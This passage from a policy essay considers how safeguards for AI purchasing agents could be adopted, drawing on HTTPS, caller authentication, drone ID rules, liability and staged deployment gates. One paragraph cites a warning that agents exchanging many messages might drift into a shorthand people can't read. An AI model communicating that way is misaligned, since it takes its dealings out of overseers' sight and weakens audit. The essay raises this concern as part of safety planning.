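
Let's Encrypt doesn't deserve all the credit for this, as Aas himself says. The EFF, a digital rights group that helped start the service, found that Let's Encrypt's first million certificates covered 2.5 million domain names, over 90% of which had never had HTTPS that browsers accepted. This suggests that the service reached sites other authorities hadn't. But among 94,000 consistently popular sites that used Let's Encrypt in 2019, 75% had previously used another authority's certificates.

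Many site owners never made a decision about encryption because their hosting company made it for them. Aas and colleagues found that large hosting companies that set up certificates for all their customers accounted for 34% of the names Let's Encrypt covered. The equivalent for agents would be a shop-software company that turned on credential checks for every seller using its product.

Encrypted websites can still be fraudulent. By some measures, more than half of phishing sites used HTTPS by 2019. Aas and colleagues argue that certificate authorities can't police phishing because they don't see what a site publishes after it gets its certificate. Likewise, an issuer that confirmed the parts firm exists wouldn't know what it later ordered.

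The comparison with agents fails because Let's Encrypt never has to check a company, as an issuer of agent credentials would. Other certificate authorities offered certificates that confirm a company's registration, but applicants had to submit documents by hand, and researchers found that website visitors didn't notice the difference. Such a check would be worth more for agents because a seller's software could read the company's name every time.

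### Caller authentication: a law that reached the large companies

Scammers can make a call appear to come from any telephone number. Caller authentication began with a law, the 2019 TRACED Act, in which the US Congress required phone companies to sign their calls. Under the system, called STIR/SHAKEN, the company where a call begins attaches a signed statement about the caller. An A-level statement means that the company knows its customer and the customer may use that number. A C-level statement identifies little more than where the call entered the network. Commissioner Olivia Trusty said in a May 2026 statement that companies had been deploying the technology for roughly five years (Trusty, 2026).

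Even so, most calls in one large sample arrived unsigned. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025* reports that 41.7% of calls arrived signed, with 30.1% at A-level, 3.3% at B-level and 8.3% at C-level. TransNexus sells call authentication software, and its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from February 2026* (2026) explains that the data come from its own customers, who received signed calls from 1,557 other companies. The sample may therefore not represent the country as a whole.

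The average combines very different rates for large and small carriers. TNS (2026), another company in the business, reports that the largest US carriers signed 85% of the traffic between them in 2025, compared with 17.5% between smaller carriers. TNS (2024) gave the same 85% figure for the large carriers in 2023, so their rate showed no visible gain in two years. TNS attributes the gap to smaller carriers being slow to replace old telephone networks with internet-based ones.

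A signature reaches its recipient only if every network along the way passes it on. If three networks each independently preserve 80% of signatures, about 51% get through. The same problem arises when agents pass authority down a chain, and the payment service at the end may receive nothing it can check.

Signed calls can also mislead. TNS (2026) finds that an A-level signature is a less reliable sign than it once was that a call is legitimate. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, is trying to fix this. Its *Enhancing STIR-SHAKEN to Combat Illegal Robocalls* (2026) proposes higher standards for the signed statements, closer checks on the companies that pass calls along, and further work on calls from abroad. Despite its flaws, caller authentication helps investigators trace calls, according to the FCC (2026).

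Agents have one advantage here, because their messages already travel over the internet and don't have to cross old telephone equipment. But while the FCC regulates the carriers that serve American callers, no regulator has a list of everyone who runs an agent, so an equivalent law for agents would miss many more of the parties it was meant to cover.

### Drones: a rule that arrived before the equipment

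Remote identification works roughly like a radio licence plate. A drone broadcasts an identifier, its position and the location of its controls, and anyone nearby with a suitable receiver can pick up the signal. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published its rule in January 2021. Manufacturers had until September 2022 to comply, and pilots had another year.

The FAA accepted a technical standard for meeting the rule only in August 2022, a few weeks before the manufacturers' deadline. When the pilots' deadline came, some pilots couldn't find the add-on devices that older drones needed. The FAA then held off enforcement until March 2024, so the rule took more than three years to reach full effect. These dates describe legal duties and don't show how many drones actually broadcast. Registration counts wouldn't show that either, because an owner can register a drone and leave the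 add-on device at home.

In 2019 the FAA proposed that drones also report their position over the internet, but it dropped that requirement from the final rule after public comment. This made compliance easier, though somebody now has to be within radio range to identify a drone.

The rule exempts the lightest recreational drones, and a determined offender can switch off the broadcast. The identifier doesn't give a bystander the owner's name, but the FAA can look the name up in its register and share it with the police. An intermediary could similarly hold the name behind an agent's credential.

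Drones are much easier to regulate than agents. A drone costs money, occupies one place and flies in airspace that a single national authority controls, whereas an agent's owner can copy it and run the copies from another country. The drone precedent is more useful on timing, because it shows that even with a clear rule and a firm date, people who want to comply can still be left waiting for the equipment they need.

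### Build early or wait for a better design?

Supporters of early action argue that adding safeguards later costs more. Chan and colleagues give a reason specific to agents. Websites could offer agents separate channels with simpler pages and higher request limits, and agents that struggle with ordinary pages would have an incentive to use them. Once agents can handle pages made for people, that incentive weakens, and site owners lose an easy way to separate agent traffic from human traffic.

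Waiting can also narrow the choice of standards. Reid and colleagues warn that agents may settle on informal habits that become hard to change once enough agents follow them. For example, agents that exchange many messages might drift into a shorthand that people can't read, which would make their dealings harder to audit.

An early standard may turn out to be wrong. Suppose it costs a seller $2,000 to build identity checks into new ordering software and $5,000 to add them to old software. A seller that builds now and later has to replace the checks pays another $5,000, for a total of $7,000. If *q* is the chance of replacement, building early costs, on average, 2,000 + 5,000*q* dollars, compared with $5,000 for waiting. Building early is cheaper only if *q* is below 60%.

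The answer changes if the design lets the seller replace just one part. If replacing it costs $1,000, building early costs at most $3,000, even if the first version is certain to fail. These prices are invented and leave out losses from fraud during the wait. Counting those losses would strengthen the case for building early.

Early standards can also favour large companies. Chan and colleagues point out that a dominant developer could gain from an identity or reputation system that doesn't work with its competitors' systems. They compare this to a restaurant that can't move its profile from Yelp to Google. Delaying standards doesn't solve the problem, because the same companies already have the networks through which a private system would spread. Requiring systems to accept each other's credentials would do more to protect newcomers.

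A common compromise is to introduce requirements in stages and revise them, but whether this works depends on who can deliver the revisions. In early 2018, the researcher Franz Rosén found that one of Let's Encrypt's methods for checking domains could fail where several customers shared a server. According to Aas and colleagues, Let's Encrypt disabled the method immediately, restored it for a few providers that weren't vulnerable and eventually replaced it. One operator controlled the service, and its certificates lasted only 90 days, so users' software had to contact it regularly to renew them. The telephone system has no central operator, and the FCC is still working to close loopholes after five years.

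A requirement for agents that can be revised should specify the function, such as tracing any order above $500 to a company, and leave the format to a separate document with a review date. Credentials should expire, and sellers should accept both the old and new versions for perhaps a year. If the format changes every six months, small sellers may reasonably wait for the next version, so the standards body should limit how often it makes changes that break existing software.

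### Who can make others adopt

Platform defaults can reach millions of users quickly, but they work best late in the process. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, October 2025) announced that from October 2026 Chrome would ask users for permission before their first visit to any public site without HTTPS. Most sites had already adopted HTTPS by the time of the announcement. Engadget's *Google Chrome will finally default to secure HTTPS connections starting in April* reports that HTTPS had accounted for 95–99% of Chrome page visits since 2020.

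In 2015, the same prompt would have appeared constantly, and people would have learned to click through it. A payment company would have a similar problem today if it warned sellers about every agent without a credential. It could start by showing credentials where they exist, then require them for large orders, and refuse agents without them only after most honest buyers have credentials.

Public procurement can help earlier because a government can set conditions for its own purchases without anyone else's agreement. A city could require that agents ordering its supplies have separate identities and keep records that the city can export. Suppliers would then have a customer for features that other buyers don't yet request. These conditions don't affect companies that don't want government business, and a long list of them favours suppliers with a legal department.

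Insurance gives firms a reason to adopt safeguards only if the savings are large enough. Suppose a check on new payees prevents a $10,000 loss that would otherwise happen once in 100 years. The expected saving is $100 a year, so an insurer can't offer a larger discount for long. If the check costs $250 a year, a firm will probably decline it. Insurers also need figures on how often agents fail. Chan and colleagues suggest that oversight layers could supply some of these, since they record which agents' actions people reject most often.

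They also warn of moral hazard. If someone else always pays to reverse a mistake, users have less reason to watch their agents. An insurer could make the firm pay the first $200 of each loss, which would give the purchasing manager a reason to monitor the agent but wouldn't ruin the firm.

Liability rules can push both sides of a transaction to adopt a standard at once. In October 2015 the US card networks changed their rules so that the cost of certain counterfeit-card fraud fell on whichever side, the bank or the shop, had not adopted chip cards. A payment network could do the same with agents. A seller that ignored a signed mandate would bear the loss from a forged order, while a bank that didn't issue mandates would bear it if the seller was ready to check one. Such a rule would be unfair before affordable tools existed, because small sellers would pay for fraud they had no practical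 way to prevent.

Laws can bind companies that would ignore every other incentive, including those whose agents mainly harm outsiders. But a legal deadline doesn't produce the standards or the experts that companies need to meet it.

The European Union's AI Act shows how hard it can be to finish standards before the rules they support take effect. Most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, were due to apply from August 2026. The European standards that would help companies comply were late, and in July 2026 the EU moved the date to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. The delay spared companies from guessing what compliance meant, but it also rewarded those that had done nothing, and companies may be less likely to believe the next deadline.

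An audit law needs enough qualified auditors as well as written rules. Suppose a law gives 300 companies a year to get an independent audit, and ten qualified firms can each complete 12 audits a year. Only 120 companies will meet the deadline, and auditing all 300 will take 30 months. The regulator can fine companies that couldn't get an audit, postpone the deadline, or accept unqualified auditors. The last option is the most dangerous because it produces certificates that can't be trusted.

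Legislators could instead start the compliance period when the regulator confirms that an approved test exists and enough auditors can perform it. Companies help write standards, so they might delay the test to delay the law. To prevent this, legislators could set a final date and require a simpler duty if the test still isn't ready by then, such as keeping records and reporting serious incidents.

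### Gates from sandbox to open use

A deployment can also advance when the evidence is good enough, rather than on a fixed date. The stages below are a suggestion for the purchasing agent, and their numbers would change with the stakes. In the sandbox, the agent trades with test sellers and no real money. In the limited pilot, 50 firms buy from 200 sellers that the operator has checked by hand. In open use, agents may buy from any seller with an accepted credential.

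| Gate | Evidence | Owner | Condition for going back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox to limited pilot | The agent passes the conformance tests, its payment service refuses all of 500 orders over the limit, and the agent loses access within a minute of revocation | The software supplier, with an outside tester | Any payment gets past a limit |
| Limited pilot to open use | 3,000 orders in a row have no unauthorised payment, two surprise revocation drills succeed, and an issuer is open to newcomers | The pilot's operator, such as a trade association | More than one unauthorised payment per 1,000 orders in a month, or a failed drill |
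| Continued open use, reviewed every six months | The operators publish incident figures, and sellers can appeal against a refusal | Whoever keeps the list of accepted issuers | An issuer loses control of its keys, or incidents rise for two months in a row |

If the orders are independent, 3,000 without an unauthorised payment show with 95% confidence that the rate of such payments is at most about one in 1,000. The pilot in the earlier example would have 6,000 orders, so it could have an unauthorised payment in the first half and still reach 3,000 orders without one in the second. With a $2,000 budget for each firm, no more than $100,000 would be at risk at any time.

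That small sum also weakens the test, because skilled criminals may ignore a pilot with $100,000 in it and attack when the system handles $100 million. After the second gate, the operator should raise the limits in steps and pay outside testers to attack the system before each increase.

Before they open a gate, the owners have to agree on the conditions for going back. Afterwards they will have customers to lose and may find reasons to treat every failure as an exception. Going back also has to be possible in practice. If the parts firm no longer employs anyone who knows how to order brackets, it will be tempted to keep the agent running even if the incident figures are bad.

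These gates apply only to the companies that take part, so another supplier can still send its agents straight to the open web. Sellers can limit the damage by accepting large unattended orders only from buyers in the scheme, as long as other buyers can still order through a person.

### Agents that are already at work

Agents are already in use, so part of the work will be repair. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, says that deployment of agents rose sharply in 2025 and into early 2026. It also finds that doubts about agents' reliability and security are holding organisations back. Reid and colleagues note that Microsoft has built a personal agent called Scout on OpenClaw's technology and sells it to organisations with added security controls.

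The tools that let AI agents buy things appear to have spread much faster than the buying itself. Stein's count of tool servers that can execute payments rose more than thirtyfold in about a year, yet agents booked fewer than two in every million of Uber's trips and deliveries in the week of Halloween. Uber's figures can't represent all online trade, and some agents may have gone unrecognised. But if agents still buy little, companies can add checks to purchases between strangers before much trade depends on doing without them.

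The firm should first restrict any agent that can pay a seller nobody has checked. It can do this today by requiring the purchasing manager's approval for each new payee. It should also stop its agent from handing authority to outside agents unless the payment service can enforce limits on that authority. Where agents exchange messages with other companies, the firm should allow only published formats that its staff can read. These restrictions slow the work somewhat, but the firm can lift them later without replacing any software.

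Retrofitting should begin with the agents that can do the most damage. Suppose the software supplier needs half a day per customer to replace borrowed logins with separate identities and set up protected records. Doing this for all 300 customers would take 150 working days. If only 40 of them let their agents spend money, the supplier can finish those customers in the first 20 days and move on to the price-comparing agents later.

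Reid and colleagues point out that today's decentralised identity systems rely on credentials that expire quickly, which doesn't suit long-running agents. For an agent that runs for months, the supplier would have to build automatic renewal and check that renewal stops when the firm withdraws the agent's authority. Sellers that tested their services only with human customers also need to retrofit them.

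The firm should postpone uses that depend on services nobody runs yet, such as paying strangers in advance based on a reputation score. Meanwhile, the purchasing agent can keep collecting quotes from unfamiliar sellers while an employee still decides whom to pay, which gives the firm much of the benefit.
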